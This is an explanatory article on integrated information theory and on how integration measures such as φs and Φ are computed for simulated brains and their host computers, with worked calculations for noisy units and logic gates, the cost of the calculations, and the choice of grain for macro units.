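# Measuring integration and consciousness at several levels of a simulated brain

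## What is measured, and in which system

A brain simulation is a computer program that calculates, in small time steps, how a brain or part of one would behave. Some researchers use these programs to compute numbers that certain theories link to consciousness. The numbers roughly measure how far a system works as one whole and how many different states it can take on while doing so. A running simulation contains more than one system that such a number could apply to.

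A model neuron's membrane voltage, the electrical difference between the inside and outside of the cell, is a variable in the program, for example a 64-bit number. An ordinary memory chip stores each bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor, so the voltage is also a pattern of charge across 64 capacitors. If an input raised the voltage of a living cell from −65 to −60 millivolts, the rise would itself open ion channels in the membrane. In the chip, the same rise produces a new pattern of charge, which does nothing to the capacitors that hold the next neuron's voltage. The processor has to fetch the number, do some arithmetic with it and write a result elsewhere, and it may use the same arithmetic circuits for every neuron in the model.

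The target system is the brain or network being simulated, and the host computer is the physical machine that runs the simulation. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues treat the two as separate physical systems and analyse both with the same mathematics. They see no reason to assume that a result for the target carries over to the host.

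Each system also has several levels. A level, or grain, is the size and time step at which someone defines the system's units, and a unit is an element with two or more states that an experimenter can set and observe. For a simulated brain the main candidates are these:

| System | Unit | Example of its states |
|---|---|---|
| Target system | brain region | high or low average activity |
| Target system | neuron | firing or silent |
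| Target system | ion channel | open or closed |
| Host computer | memory cell or logic gate | 1 or 0 |

For a real brain, Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, also list proteins, organelles, synaptic vesicles, synapses and tightly connected groups of neurons, each with its own characteristic timescale. A micro unit is a unit at the finest level under consideration, and a macro unit groups several micro units or several time steps. In a simulation, the programmer chooses the target's finest level. A model with one variable per brain region has no neurons to measure, although the number of gates in the host that runs it is unchanged.

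### Why integration and differentiation

The number of neurons in a structure is a poor guide to whether consciousness depends on it. The cerebellum has about four times as many neurons as the cerebral cortex, yet people can lose much of it and stay conscious, while widespread damage to the back and middle of the cortex affects consciousness directly. Tononi and Boly attribute the difference to wiring. The cerebellum consists of small zones that work largely independently and pass signals forward. Together the zones have a huge number of possible states, which is what differentiation means here, but they lack integration, the mutual influence that makes it impossible to split a system into parts without losing something.

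During a seizure, by contrast, neurons across large regions fire in synchrony, so the parts are far from independent, yet the patient may lose consciousness. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to a loss of differentiation, because the synchrony leaves the brain with only a narrow set of states.

Dreamless sleep is harder to classify. The cortex stays active, but its neurons repeatedly fire in a burst and soon fall silent for tens to hundreds of milliseconds. When experimenters electrically stimulated the cortex of epilepsy patients during wakefulness, the pulse set off a chain of responses locked in time to it. During slow-wave sleep, it set off one stereotyped wave and then a silence, and the activity that resumed was no longer locked in time to the pulse. Tononi and Boly interpret this first as a loss of differentiation, because most inputs end in the same silence. Marshall and colleagues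 interpret it as a loss of integration, because the silence breaks the causal chain. Tononi is an author of both texts, and the two properties are evidently hard to separate in a sleeping brain.

Each of these observations is compatible with more than one theory. Marshall and colleagues concede that many newer theories are also said to account for the balance of integration and differentiation, but argue that only their own theory predicted it before the experiments.

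### Integrated information theory

Their own is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and which he and his collaborators have revised several times since. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current version. Its starting point is experience. Someone who wakes up and sees a bedroom has an experience that exists for that person, is this one and no other, does not come apart into a left half and a right half, has a definite extent, and contains a wall, a bed and a body in certain relations. IIT's proponents hold that every conceivable experience has these five properties, and they turn each of them into a requirement on physical units. The requirements are the theory's five postulates:

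- Intrinsicality: the units must make a difference to one another. What they do to anything outside the set does not count.
- Information: in its current state, the set must pick out one particular earlier state as its cause and one particular later state as its effect.
- Integration: it must do so as a whole. If one can cut the set into parts and lose nothing, it fails.
- Exclusion: the set must have a definite border and a definite grain. Among overlapping sets, and among coarser and finer ways of defining the units, only the one with the highest integration qualifies.
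- Composition: smaller groups of units within the set must have causes and effects of their own inside it, and these can overlap.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* uses a digital camera as an example of a system that lacks integration. The camera's light sensors record a picture that gives a viewer a lot of information, but no sensor influences another, so the sensors integrate none of it.

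The postulates define two quantities. System integrated information, written φs, measures how much a system in its current state specifies its own past and future as a whole rather than as separate parts. Computing it requires finding the cut that makes the least difference to the system. A complex is a set of units with a higher φs than any set that overlaps it. Within a complex, each group of units with an irreducible cause and effect is a distinction, and each overlap among causes or effects is a relation. Structure integrated information, written Φ, is the sum of the integrated information of all distinctions and relations.

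IIT then identifies experience with the cause-effect structure that the distinctions and relations compose. The shape of the structure accounts for what the experience is like, and Φ is the quantity of consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that even saying such a system generates consciousness is too weak, since the theory treats consciousness as basic to the system, as mass is basic to a particle.

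Under IIT's exclusion postulate, if φs is higher for groups of neurons than for single neurons or ion channels, only the groups are units of the conscious system, and the values at other levels have no bearing on experience. Tononi and Boly give the example of units the size of minicolumns, narrow columns of cortical neurons, that update about every 30 milliseconds. In that case, if one neuron's firing changed but its minicolumn's state did not, the experience would stay the same. Anyone applying IIT to a simulated brain therefore cannot average over levels or choose the level that is easiest to measure.

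The weak point is the step from experience to physics. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, not a proof, and a reader can accept every claim about experience and still reject it. An epiphenomenalist, for instance, holds that conscious states have causes but no effects, so the existence of an experience would not imply that something with causal power over itself must underlie it. Someone who rejects the step can still compute φs to describe how a system's parts affect one another, but not to measure consciousness.

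### Causal, time-series and perturbation measures

φs and Φ are causal measures, and they need a great deal of input. The mathematics starts from a transition probability matrix, a table that gives the probability of each next state after someone has set the system to each current state. For four units with two states each the table has 16 rows. For 100 units it has about 10³⁰.

Recording the system as it runs gives the wrong table, though it would be far less work. Suppose two neurons always fire together because a third drives both. A recording shows a perfect correlation between them. To learn that one has no influence on the other, an experimenter has to force it to fire while holding the third fixed. A system running without intervention also enters some states often and others never, whereas IIT gives every possible state equal weight.

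Nobody can carry out this procedure in a living brain. The matrix is much easier to obtain for an artificial system because, as Marshall and colleagues point out, one can derive it from the circuit diagram and the update rules. One must still search through all the cuts, subsets and grains. Tononi and Boly give upper limits for what a complex of *n* two-state units can contain: 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 1), minus one, relations. For four units, the limits are 15 distinctions and 32,767 relations. For ten units, the limit on relations has 308 digits.

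Time-series measures avoid the problem by using recorded activity, such as an electroencephalogram, a list of spikes, or the output of a simulation, so nobody has to set the system's states. Roughly, they measure how much information the whole system generates beyond what its parts generate separately. In *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, Tegmark (2016) classified the ways of defining this precisely by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare, and how they compare them. These options give 420 combinations, of which a handful have the minimum set of desirable properties he required.

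The choice among the remaining measures affects the result. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, ran six candidate measures on simulated networks of eight nodes with simple linear dynamics and random noise. No two measures agreed consistently across the analyses, and only some appeared to track the intended combination of integration and segregation. If measures disagree on networks this simple, a value from a large brain model means little until one knows which formula produced it. Marshall and colleagues report that no one has systematically checked several of the best-known formulas against exact values of φs, and they conclude that such measures cannot reliably test IIT.

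The two kinds of measure are also likely to give different results when neurons are silent. IIT predicts that neurons that are silent but able to fire contribute to consciousness as active ones do, because they keep their causal power. A recording from a completely silent network has no variation, so a time-series measure could not detect this contribution even with better estimation methods.

Perturbation measures are a compromise. The experimenter gives the system a limited set of brief pushes and records the responses, instead of using the full table of states. The best-known example is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how widespread and varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Tononi and Boly report that PCI was always high in people who were awake or dreaming, including those dreaming vividly under the anaesthetic ketamine, and low in dreamless sleep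 and dreamless anaesthesia. They still call it only a "crude proxy" for the brain's capacity for integrated information.

PCI is trusted because of that match with what people said about their experiences, and this reason would still hold if IIT turned out to be false. A simulation provides no such reports to check PCI against. A high value in a simulation is informative to the extent that the model responds to a perturbation for the same reasons a brain does.

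Only IIT identifies its measure with the quantity of consciousness. Researchers who use time-series measures or PCI treat them as indicators, much as a doctor treats a fever as a sign of infection. These indicators may give false negatives or false positives when researchers apply them to software instead of human brains.

### How contested IIT is

In September 2023, 124 scholars signed an open letter that labelled IIT pseudoscience, as reported in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. They objected, among other things, that if any system that integrates information is conscious, then plants might be conscious too, at least a little. The signatories made a fuller case in March 2025 in *What Makes a Theory of Consciousness Unscientific* (IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and Cheng, 2025), arguing that nobody could test the core claims of IIT even in principle.

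The defenders answered in the same journal. In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2025) pointed to decades of conceptual, mathematical and empirical work, and saw the attack as a sign of a crisis in the rival view that consciousness is a matter of computation and function. The New York Times (2025) quoted their statement that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field in the quarrel. Seth is also one of the three researchers who compared the six measures on eight nodes.

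The largest experimental test so far came from the Cogitate consortium, an adversarial collaboration in which proponents of IIT and of a rival theory, global neuronal workspace theory, agreed in advance with neutral researchers on what would count as a failure. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex in a leading role. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. The consortium showed 256 people faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and recorded their brain activity with three methods.

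Each theory made a prediction that the results did not support. As IIT predicted, activity in parts of the posterior cortex lasted about as long as the picture was shown. But IIT also predicted that areas within the posterior cortex would stay synchronised for that time, and the consortium did not find this. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of prefrontal activity when the picture disappeared, but this was generally missing.

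The experiment settles little about the values of φs, which nobody computed in any of the participants. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested proposals about where in the brain each theory's mechanism sits. Proponents could revise those proposals and keep the mathematics. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper on measurement gaps across theories of consciousness, argues that the more consequential lesson concerns the measurements, not the theories. Testing continues in animals, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on both theories in monkeys and mice.

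The objection that IIT is untestable has some merit, particularly for simulated brains. Tononi and Boly accept that the evidence for IIT must ultimately come from adult humans, who can report their experiences. But researchers have only proxies for φs in humans. They can compute it exactly only in small networks of gates, which can't report any experiences.

Different studies have measured simulated systems at different levels. Researchers have calculated exact values for systems of a few units, but have used time-series or perturbation measures for models of a whole cortex or of thousands of neurons. These measures share no common scale, so if a model cortex scores high and a computer's gates score low, the difference may come from the level, the system or the formula.

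## Integrated information computed exactly in one noisy unit

A single unit with two states is the smallest system that has a value of φs, and the value can be computed on a pocket calculator. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* (Mayner, Marshall and Tononi, *Entropy*, April 2026) uses such a unit to explain its revision of the measure. The unit copies its own state imperfectly. At each time step, it keeps its current state with probability *p* and switches to the other state with probability 1 − *p*.

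The procedure for larger systems is the same, except that one must also cut the system into parts. A single unit has no parts, so this step applies only to systems of two or more units.

### One unit, step by step

Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and that the unit is ON. The calculation starts from the transition probability matrix. An experimenter sets the unit to ON many times and records the state that follows, then does the same for OFF:

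| Experimenter sets the unit to | Probability that it is OFF next | Probability that it is ON next |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| ON | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The next step is to find the effect state that the unit specifies, which is roughly the next state that becomes more likely because the unit is ON now. IIT uses the intrinsic difference for this. If a state has probability *a* in one distribution and *b* in another, the intrinsic difference is the largest value of *a*·log2(*a*/*b*) across all states. The logarithm measures how far the probability has risen from *b* to *a*, and multiplying by *a* discounts the rise if the state is still unlikely. The result is in intrinsic bits (ibits), which are bits weighted by a probability.

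Here *a* is the probability of a next state given that the unit is ON, and *b* is that probability averaged over both settings of the unit, which is 0.5. For a next state of ON, the calculation gives 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5), or 0.763. For OFF, it gives 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or −0.232. The specified effect state is therefore ON, and the unit's intrinsic specification is 0.763 ibits.

The same reasoning in reverse gives the specified cause state. If both earlier states are treated as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that a unit now ON was ON before. The specified cause is therefore also ON, with the same 0.763 ibits. In larger systems, the cause and effect values can differ. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) describes four deterministic units, two of which follow the same rule, so that two different pasts lead to the same present. The effect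 value is 3 ibits and the cause value is 1.5, and IIT keeps the smaller one.

Intrinsic differentiation measures how uncertain the specified state is. It equals −log2 of that state's probability, so it is 0 when the state is certain and 1 when its probability is one half. For *p* = 0.9 it is 0.152.

For a single unit, φs is the smaller of specification and differentiation:

φs = min{*p*·log2(2*p*), −log2(*p*)}

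With *p* = 0.9 this gives 0.152 ibits. Other values of *p* give the following:

| *p* | Specification | Differentiation | φs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.158 | 0.737 | 0.158 |
| 0.7 | 0.340 | 0.515 | 0.340 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.8 | 0.542 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| 0.9 | 0.763 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Specification rises with *p* and differentiation falls, so a copier's φs is highest where they meet, at *p* = 0.744, when the unit keeps its state about three times in four. Below *p* = 0.5, the unit is an imperfect NOT gate, which switches state more often than it stays, and the values mirror those above 0.5. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) reports the same peak, computed with PyPhi, the open-source program that implements IIT's definitions.

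### Why a deterministic unit now scores zero

Before this revision, the measure counted only specification. In the version of IIT that Albantakis and colleagues published in October 2023, a perfect copier would have the highest possible value for a single unit, 1 ibit.

Mayner and colleagues argue that this omits something the theory's own postulates require. An experimenter can set a perfect copier to ON, then to OFF, and see that its state makes a difference to what follows. But if the unit is ON and nobody interferes, it was always ON and always will be. It has no alternatives, so in their view it can't make a difference to itself. They take the minimum of the two terms because of a principle IIT already used elsewhere, "nothing exists more than the least it exists".

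Someone who accepts IIT's postulates could reasonably want a further argument for treating the two halves of the measure differently. Specification compares the actual probability with an average over every setting, including the OFF state that an undisturbed perfect copier would never enter. Specification therefore relies on alternatives that only an experimenter could produce, while the other half of the measure excludes them.

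The revision can reverse how two systems rank by intrinsic information. In another example from Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, four interconnected deterministic units have 4 ibits of intrinsic information under the old definition. If one unit becomes noisy, so that it enters the expected state with a probability of only 0.6, the system has 1.95 ibits. Under the new definition, the deterministic system has 0 ibits and the noisy one has −log2(0.6), or 0.737. Because φs can never exceed intrinsic information, the deterministic system now has a φs of zero however densely its units are connected. In a simulated brain, the modeller's choice of how much noise to include therefore affects the result directly.

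A deterministic machine may still have a nonzero φs at some levels. Mayner and colleagues distinguish differentiation from randomness, and point out that grouping fine states into coarser ones can supply alternatives even when the fine dynamics are nearly deterministic. Suppose that a group of units counts as active in four different configurations, three of which always lead to another active configuration, while the fourth always leads to silence. These transitions are deterministic, but if each configuration is equally likely, an active group stays active with a probability of 0.75, which gives the group a differentiation of 0.415 ibits. Fluctuations outside the group can add more. To qualify as a unit, a grouping must also meet further conditions, which are part of choosing the level.

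### Cutting a system of two units

Tanabe's smallest network has two units, A and B. At each step, each unit copies the other's last state, and each copy is correct with probability *p*. Suppose both are ON and *p* is 0.75. The chance that both are ON at the next step is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625. The average of this chance over the pair's four possible starting states is 0.25. Specification is therefore 0.5625 × log2(0.5625/0.25), or 0.658 ibits, and differentiation is 0.830.

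To test whether the pair works as one whole, one severs a connection and replaces its signal with a coin flip. The unit at the receiving end then has an even chance of being ON. There are three ways to cut the pair, and for each one the intrinsic difference between the intact and the cut system measures the loss:

| Severed connection | Chance that both are ON next | Loss in ibits | Loss per connection |
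|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| B to A | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.329 |
| both | 0.25 | 0.658 | 0.329 |

The minimum partition in IIT is the cut across which the system is weakest. Cuts are compared by their loss divided by the number of possible connections they sever, but the weakest cut's undivided loss is used from then on. Here all three cuts tie, and a tie-breaking rule selects the one with the largest undivided loss, which is 0.658. The cause side gives the same number. With several units, φs is the smallest of the cause-side loss, the effect-side loss, and the intrinsic information, so φs for this pair is 0.658 ibits. Without the tie rule it would be half that. The rule rests on a principle of maximal existence, and the search for the weakest cut rests on a principle of minimal existence. The experience-based axioms alone don't make it obvious which principle should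 apply at which step.

The loss is divided by the number of connections because separating one unit from a large system severs few of them. A search for the smallest raw loss would tend to select such cuts and could miss a real weak point between two large halves. Cuts also need a direction, because a unit may receive signals from the rest of a system but send none back. Severing its connections in both directions would produce a loss, so the unit would look like part of the whole. Severing only its outputs produces no loss, so the system's φs is zero.

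Marshall, Grasso and colleagues use the older measure to show how weak points lower φs in three systems, each with four noisy units. With symmetrical wiring, φs is 0.339, or 48 per cent of the system's intrinsic information. With two strongly connected pairs and weak links between them, it is 0.148, or 21 per cent. With three strongly connected units and a fourth weakly attached, it is 0.063, or 10 per cent.

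Tanabe also considers two units that each copy themselves. If both are ON and *p* is 0.75, every next state has the same probability as it does for the pair that copy each other. But φs is zero for the self-copying pair, because separating the units loses nothing.

With the revised measure, φs for the mutually copying pair peaks at 0.747 ibits when *p* is 0.772. Tanabe derives a formula for a ring of any number *n* of units, each copying its neighbour, with all of them ON:

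φs = min{2*p*ⁿ·log2(2*p*), −*n*·log2(*p*)}

For ten units the peak is 0.943 ibits at *p* = 0.937. As the ring grows, the peak approaches 1 ibit and the best *p* approaches 1, because many small chances of error add up to a substantial chance that some unit departs from the expected state. In a ring of a thousand units, the best error rate is about 0.07 per cent per unit, so the revision doesn't require the parts of a large system to be unreliable. The formula doesn't extend to real brains and computers, whose wiring is much more complicated than a ring.

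### From φs to a complex and to Φ

In a network of several units, every subset is a candidate system. To find the complexes, one computes φs for every subset, keeps the subset with the highest value, discards every subset that overlaps it, and repeats the search among the rest. The preprint of IIT 4.0 fixed the units outside the subset in their current state when computing both causes and effects. The published version still does so for effects, but for causes it averages over the states those units could have been in just before, weighted by their probability given the current state.

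Albantakis and colleagues give an example with three noisy units, A, B and C. By the older measure, φs is 0.06 for A alone, 0.17 for A and B together, and 0.13 for all three. A and B therefore form a complex, and C is excluded although it interacts with them.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues apply the repeated search to eight units and find three complexes: a single unit with a strong connection to itself (φs = 0.49), a cluster of five units (0.12) and a noisy pair (0.06). The five units form a complex because strong connections link them in a closed loop. When the researchers built up the cluster one unit at a time, φs stayed low until the fifth unit closed the loop, because with four or fewer units some cut could always avoid the strong connections.

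Mayner and colleagues use a six-unit network to show how the revision affects this search. A parameter *K* controls how sharply each unit responds to its inputs, so a higher *K* means less noise. When *K* is below about 0.775, the network splits into two-unit complexes. Above that value, all six units form one complex. The revision doesn't affect this threshold, since differentiation begins to limit φs only when *K* exceeds about 2.839. (A caption in the paper reverses the two regimes, but the text and the definitions agree.) The original example used *K* = 4, so the new requirement lowers its φs. φs peaks at an intermediate amount of noise.

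Once the search has found a complex, one can calculate its Φ. For each group of units within the complex, called a mechanism, one considers every set of units it might affect. One finds each set's specified state, then the weakest cut between the mechanism and that set, and keeps the set with the highest integrated information. One then does the same for causes. The smaller of the two values is φd, the integrated information of the distinction. A distinction counts only if its cause and effect agree with the states that the complex as a whole specifies.

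Two distinctions are related if they involve the same unit in the same state. A distinction's φd per unit is its φd divided by the number of units in its cause and effect. The value of a relation is the smaller of the two distinctions' φd per unit, multiplied by the number of units they share. Suppose one distinction has its cause in unit A and its effect in unit B, with a φd of 0.2, or 0.1 per unit. Another has its cause in B and its effect in C, with a φd of 0.3, or 0.15 per unit. They share only B, so their relation has a value of 0.1. If the complex contained nothing else, Φ would be 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.6.

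The single copier has one distinction, in which ON is both the cause and the effect. Since the cause and effect overlap on the same unit in the same state, the distinction also has a relation with itself. Under the 2023 formulas, the distinction and the relation each contribute *p*·log2(2*p*), so at *p* = 0.744 the unit has a Φ of about 0.85.

A high φs doesn't imply a high Φ. The self-connected unit in the eight-unit network has four times the φs of the five-unit cluster. But a single unit can have at most one distinction and one relation, whereas five units can have up to 31 distinctions and about 2.1 billion relations.

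### How quickly the calculation grows

The following table shows how much an exact calculation of φs requires. The numbers of cuts come from Tanabe, who counted every distinct way to sever connections in systems of two to eight units.

| Units | States | Entries in the matrix | Candidate systems | Distinct cuts of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
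| 3 | 8 | 64 | 7 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 256 | 15 | 150 |
| 6 | 64 | 4,096 | 63 | 7,896 |
| 8 | 256 | 65,536 | 255 | 510,313 |

Each added unit multiplies the number of cuts by about seven or eight in this range. *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026) describes the search as growing with the factorial of the number of units. Finding the complexes among eight units also requires searching the cuts of every candidate system, for a total of about 1.3 million cuts for one current state and about 330 million for all 256 states.

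Calculating Φ requires a further search. Eight units have 255 possible mechanisms, and each could have its cause or its effect in any of 255 sets of units. That makes about 130,000 combinations, and each needs its own search for the weakest cut.

Some shortcuts reduce the computation and keep the result exact. If the units in a network influence one another only from one time step to the next, the experimenter needs just one probability per unit for each current state, which for eight units means 2,048 entries instead of 65,536. Albantakis and colleagues can also calculate the total value of all relations directly from the distinctions, without listing each relation. Even so, exact evaluation is limited to roughly a dozen units, according to *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (Mayeux, 2026).

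Mathematical proofs can cover larger networks when the wiring is very regular. Tanabe's formula gives exact values of φs for a ring of any size. Mayeux studies another ring, in which each unit turns ON when an odd number of units among itself and its next two neighbours are ON. He proves that the whole ring is a complex by the 2023 measure whenever it has at least eight units and its size isn't a multiple of three. He also proves a lower bound on Φ for the state in which all the units are ON. This bound exceeds 26 million for 20 units and 10⁴⁶ for 40. The proof-checking program Lean verified both results.

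Every unit in Mayeux's ring is deterministic, though. Under the revised definition, φs for the whole ring is therefore zero, and the ring is no longer a complex at the level of its units. The same network can have an astronomically large Φ under the October 2023 version of IIT and not qualify for a Φ value under the April 2026 version, which is a good reason to state the version along with any value.

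Irregular networks, including any plausible brain model, need approximation. *Graph neural networks for integrated information and major complex estimation* proposes one based on machine learning. Graph neural networks take a network's nodes and connections as input, and here they estimate its integrated information and identify its main complex. This could require much less computation than an exact calculation, but researchers can check the estimates only on networks small enough to have exact values. Good agreement on networks of ten units would not guarantee good estimates for ten thousand. Mayeux makes the related point that architectures whose exact values grow at very different rates can look almost the same at the sizes software can handle.

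*Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood* (2026) notes that nobody has computed IIT's algorithm for a realistic model of any physical system. The existing examples use two-state units that update in discrete steps and have no memory beyond the last step. Besides taking a long time, a full calculation would have to compare all possible groupings of units, time steps and states, and nobody has worked out how to do that search.

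According to the same paper, the algorithm doesn't apply to continuous variables without definite limits, such as a neuron's membrane voltage, because IIT gives every state equal weight, which is impossible over an unlimited range. A simulation technically avoids this problem, since a 64-bit number has at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values. But weighting those values equally would make the result depend on the programmer's choice of number format, which has nothing to do with the neuron. Before applying φs to a model neuron, someone has to decide which voltages count as the same state.

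## Choosing the level at which two gates count as one unit

In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026) use two logic gates, A and B, to show how IIT compares a finer level with a coarser one. Both are AND gates, which should turn ON only if both of their inputs are ON. Each gate's inputs are its own last state and the other gate's last state, and each gate makes mistakes with probability *p* = 0.05.

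If both gates are ON, each stays ON with probability 0.95. Otherwise each gate is ON at the next step with probability 0.05, except that a gate that is OFF while its neighbour is ON has a probability of 0.06. Without this extra 0.01, cutting the connections would make no difference while both gates are OFF, and φs would be zero. The micro-level transition probability matrix is:

| Set to | Both OFF next | Only A ON next | Only B ON next | Both ON next |
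|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both OFF | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Only A ON | 0.893 | 0.047 | 0.057 | 0.003 |
| Only B ON | 0.893 | 0.057 | 0.047 | 0.003 |
| Both ON | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

To treat the gates as one macro unit, one needs a mapping, a rule that assigns each joint state of the gates to one of the macro unit's two states. Marshall and colleagues count the macro unit as ON if both gates are ON, and as OFF in the other three cases. To set it to OFF, an experimenter puts the gates into each of those three configurations equally often. The chance that both gates are ON next is then the average of 0.0025, 0.003 and 0.003:

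| Set macro unit to | OFF next | ON next |
|---|---|---|
| OFF | 0.9972 | 0.0028 |
| ON | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

When both gates are OFF, the 2023 measure gives a φs of 0 for either gate alone, 0.005 for the pair and 0.788 for the macro unit. The macro unit is a noisy copier, much like the single unit in the previous section. Given that it is OFF now, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.911 that it was OFF before, so its φs is 0.911 × log2(0.9972/0.5473) = 0.788.

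The pair scores so low because the gates depend strongly on each other only when both are ON. While both are OFF, replacing B's signal to A with a coin flip raises A's chance of turning ON from 0.05 to 0.055. The macro unit has no parts to separate, so it keeps all of its intrinsic information.

### The same gates under the revised measure

Mayner and colleagues reanalysed this pair with their revised measure, which also requires a system to have alternative states available to it. They report that the macro unit has a higher φs than the pair only when *p* is between 0.096 and 0.5. At *p* = 0.05, an OFF macro unit stays OFF with a probability of 0.9972, so its differentiation is only 0.004 ibits. The pair's differentiation is 0.005 ibits, which reverses the result of the published example.

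The published crossing at 0.096 is doubtful. Working through the formulas in the two articles by hand reproduces the published 0.005 and 0.788 but puts the crossing near 0.056. At *p* = 0.1, the formulas give 0.005 for the pair and 0.015 for the macro unit, although values this near a crossing at 0.096 should be almost equal. Mayner and colleagues have released their code, which anyone can use to check the result. The pair has the higher value at *p* = 0.05 wherever the crossing falls between these two figures.

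A bigger reservation is that Mayner and colleagues kept the mapping fixed. There are 14 ways to map the four joint states of two gates to ON and OFF, and IIT requires the mapping with the highest φs. Marshall and colleagues tried all 14 with the older measure. A search with the revised measure selects a different mapping, in which the macro unit is OFF only if both gates are OFF. An OFF unit then stays OFF with a probability of 0.9025, which leaves it more alternatives.

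The next table gives φs at *p* = 0.05. The values 0.005 and 0.788 are published, and the rest are hand calculations from the same formulas.

| How the gates count | Both OFF, 2023 measure | Both OFF, 2026 measure | Both ON, 2023 measure | Both ON, 2026 measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate units | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.671 | 0.014 |
| One unit, ON only if both gates are ON | 0.788 | 0.004 | 0.898 | 0.005 |
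| One unit, OFF only if both gates are OFF | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.278 |

So the two gates still count as one unit under the revised measure, but that unit is defined differently. In a brain model, the corresponding choice is whether a group of neurons counts as active when all of them fire or when any of them does.

The winning level can also depend on the current state. The gates count as one unit under the 2023 measure while both are OFF, and as two while both are ON. A modeller therefore can't determine the right level from the wiring and use it for the whole run.

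### Coarse-graining, black-boxing and longer time steps

Both mappings above are coarse-grainings, in which a macro unit's state depends on how many of its constituents are ON and not on which ones. Temperature similarly depends on the average energy of the molecules and not on what each one is doing.

Marshall and colleagues give a larger example with four gates in two pairs. Each gate is very likely to turn ON if both gates of the other pair are ON, while gates within a pair influence each other only weakly. When all four are OFF, φs is 0.004 for a single gate, 0.044 for a pair and 0.020 for the whole set. If each pair is treated as one macro unit that is ON only when both its gates are ON, the system of two macro units has a φs of 1.004. Grouping raises φs here because it merges many improbable micro states into a few probable macro states.

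That value comes from the 2023 measure. With the same mapping, the revised measure gives about 0.020, which is less than the value for a single pair of ungrouped gates. If each macro unit is instead OFF only when both its gates are OFF, the value is about 0.207, and grouping again gives the higher value.

Black-boxing takes a macro unit's state from one or a few of its constituents, usually an output, and ignores the rest. It suits units with specialised parts. Averaging a neuron's ion channels with its synapses would blur what each does, whereas a black box could record only whether the cell spikes. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, eight gates form two halves of four, and each half roughly copies the other's output. The highest φs of any set of ungrouped gates is 0.135. When each half becomes a black box defined by its output gate, φs is 1.118, again by the older measure.

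Each black box in that example also spans two time steps, because a signal needs two steps to pass through it. In general, a macro unit's state can depend on any sequence of recent micro states. The sequence always ends at the current one, so the macro state can change at every micro step even if the sequence covers eight steps.

Under the revised measure, a single unit that is nearly deterministic can gain from longer steps because its errors accumulate. For example, a copier that keeps its state with a probability of 0.9 has a φs of 0.152. When observed every second step, it is in the same state with a probability of 0.82, and its φs is 0.286. A perfectly deterministic unit cannot gain in this way. Marshall and colleagues state that accumulating errors prevent any single unit from gaining from longer steps, which is true of the older measure but not the revised one.

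However the gates are grouped, a macro unit must have exactly two states. A third state, such as medium activity between low and high, would need some internal mechanism to tell it apart from the others. Cuts between macro units would leave that mechanism intact, so the analysis would attribute to the macro level causal power that belongs to the micro level. An experimenter may still describe a neuron group by its firing rate, but in IIT two rates count as the same state if they fall on the same side of the line between low and high.

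A simulated agent with more realistic wiring had two sensors, two motors and some internal units, all made of simple elements such as AND gates. Researchers analysed three of the internal units, A, B and C, both as black boxes and as the 43 elements inside them. They used an earlier definition of Φ, which measures how much the weakest cut changes the system's whole cause-effect structure. Φ was 0.032 for the 43 elements and 0.213 for the three black boxes.

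The weakest cut at both levels severed the same single connection inside unit B. At the micro level, this affected only the two elements at its ends, out of 43. But one of those elements helps determine B's output, so at the macro level the cut also changed how A and C constrain B. The macro units also constrained one another more strongly before the cut. The average integrated information of their mechanisms was 0.27, compared with 0.16 at the micro level.

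Marshall and colleagues would now make this comparison differently. They argue that if a system consists of macro units from its own perspective, cuts should pass between those units, not through them. Without cuts through a macro unit, a weak connection inside it could go undetected, so each macro unit now has to pass a separate test.

### Why a unit has to hold together

A macro unit must be "maximally irreducible within", which means that its constituents, taken together, must have a φs above zero and above that of any other valid system made from some or all of them.

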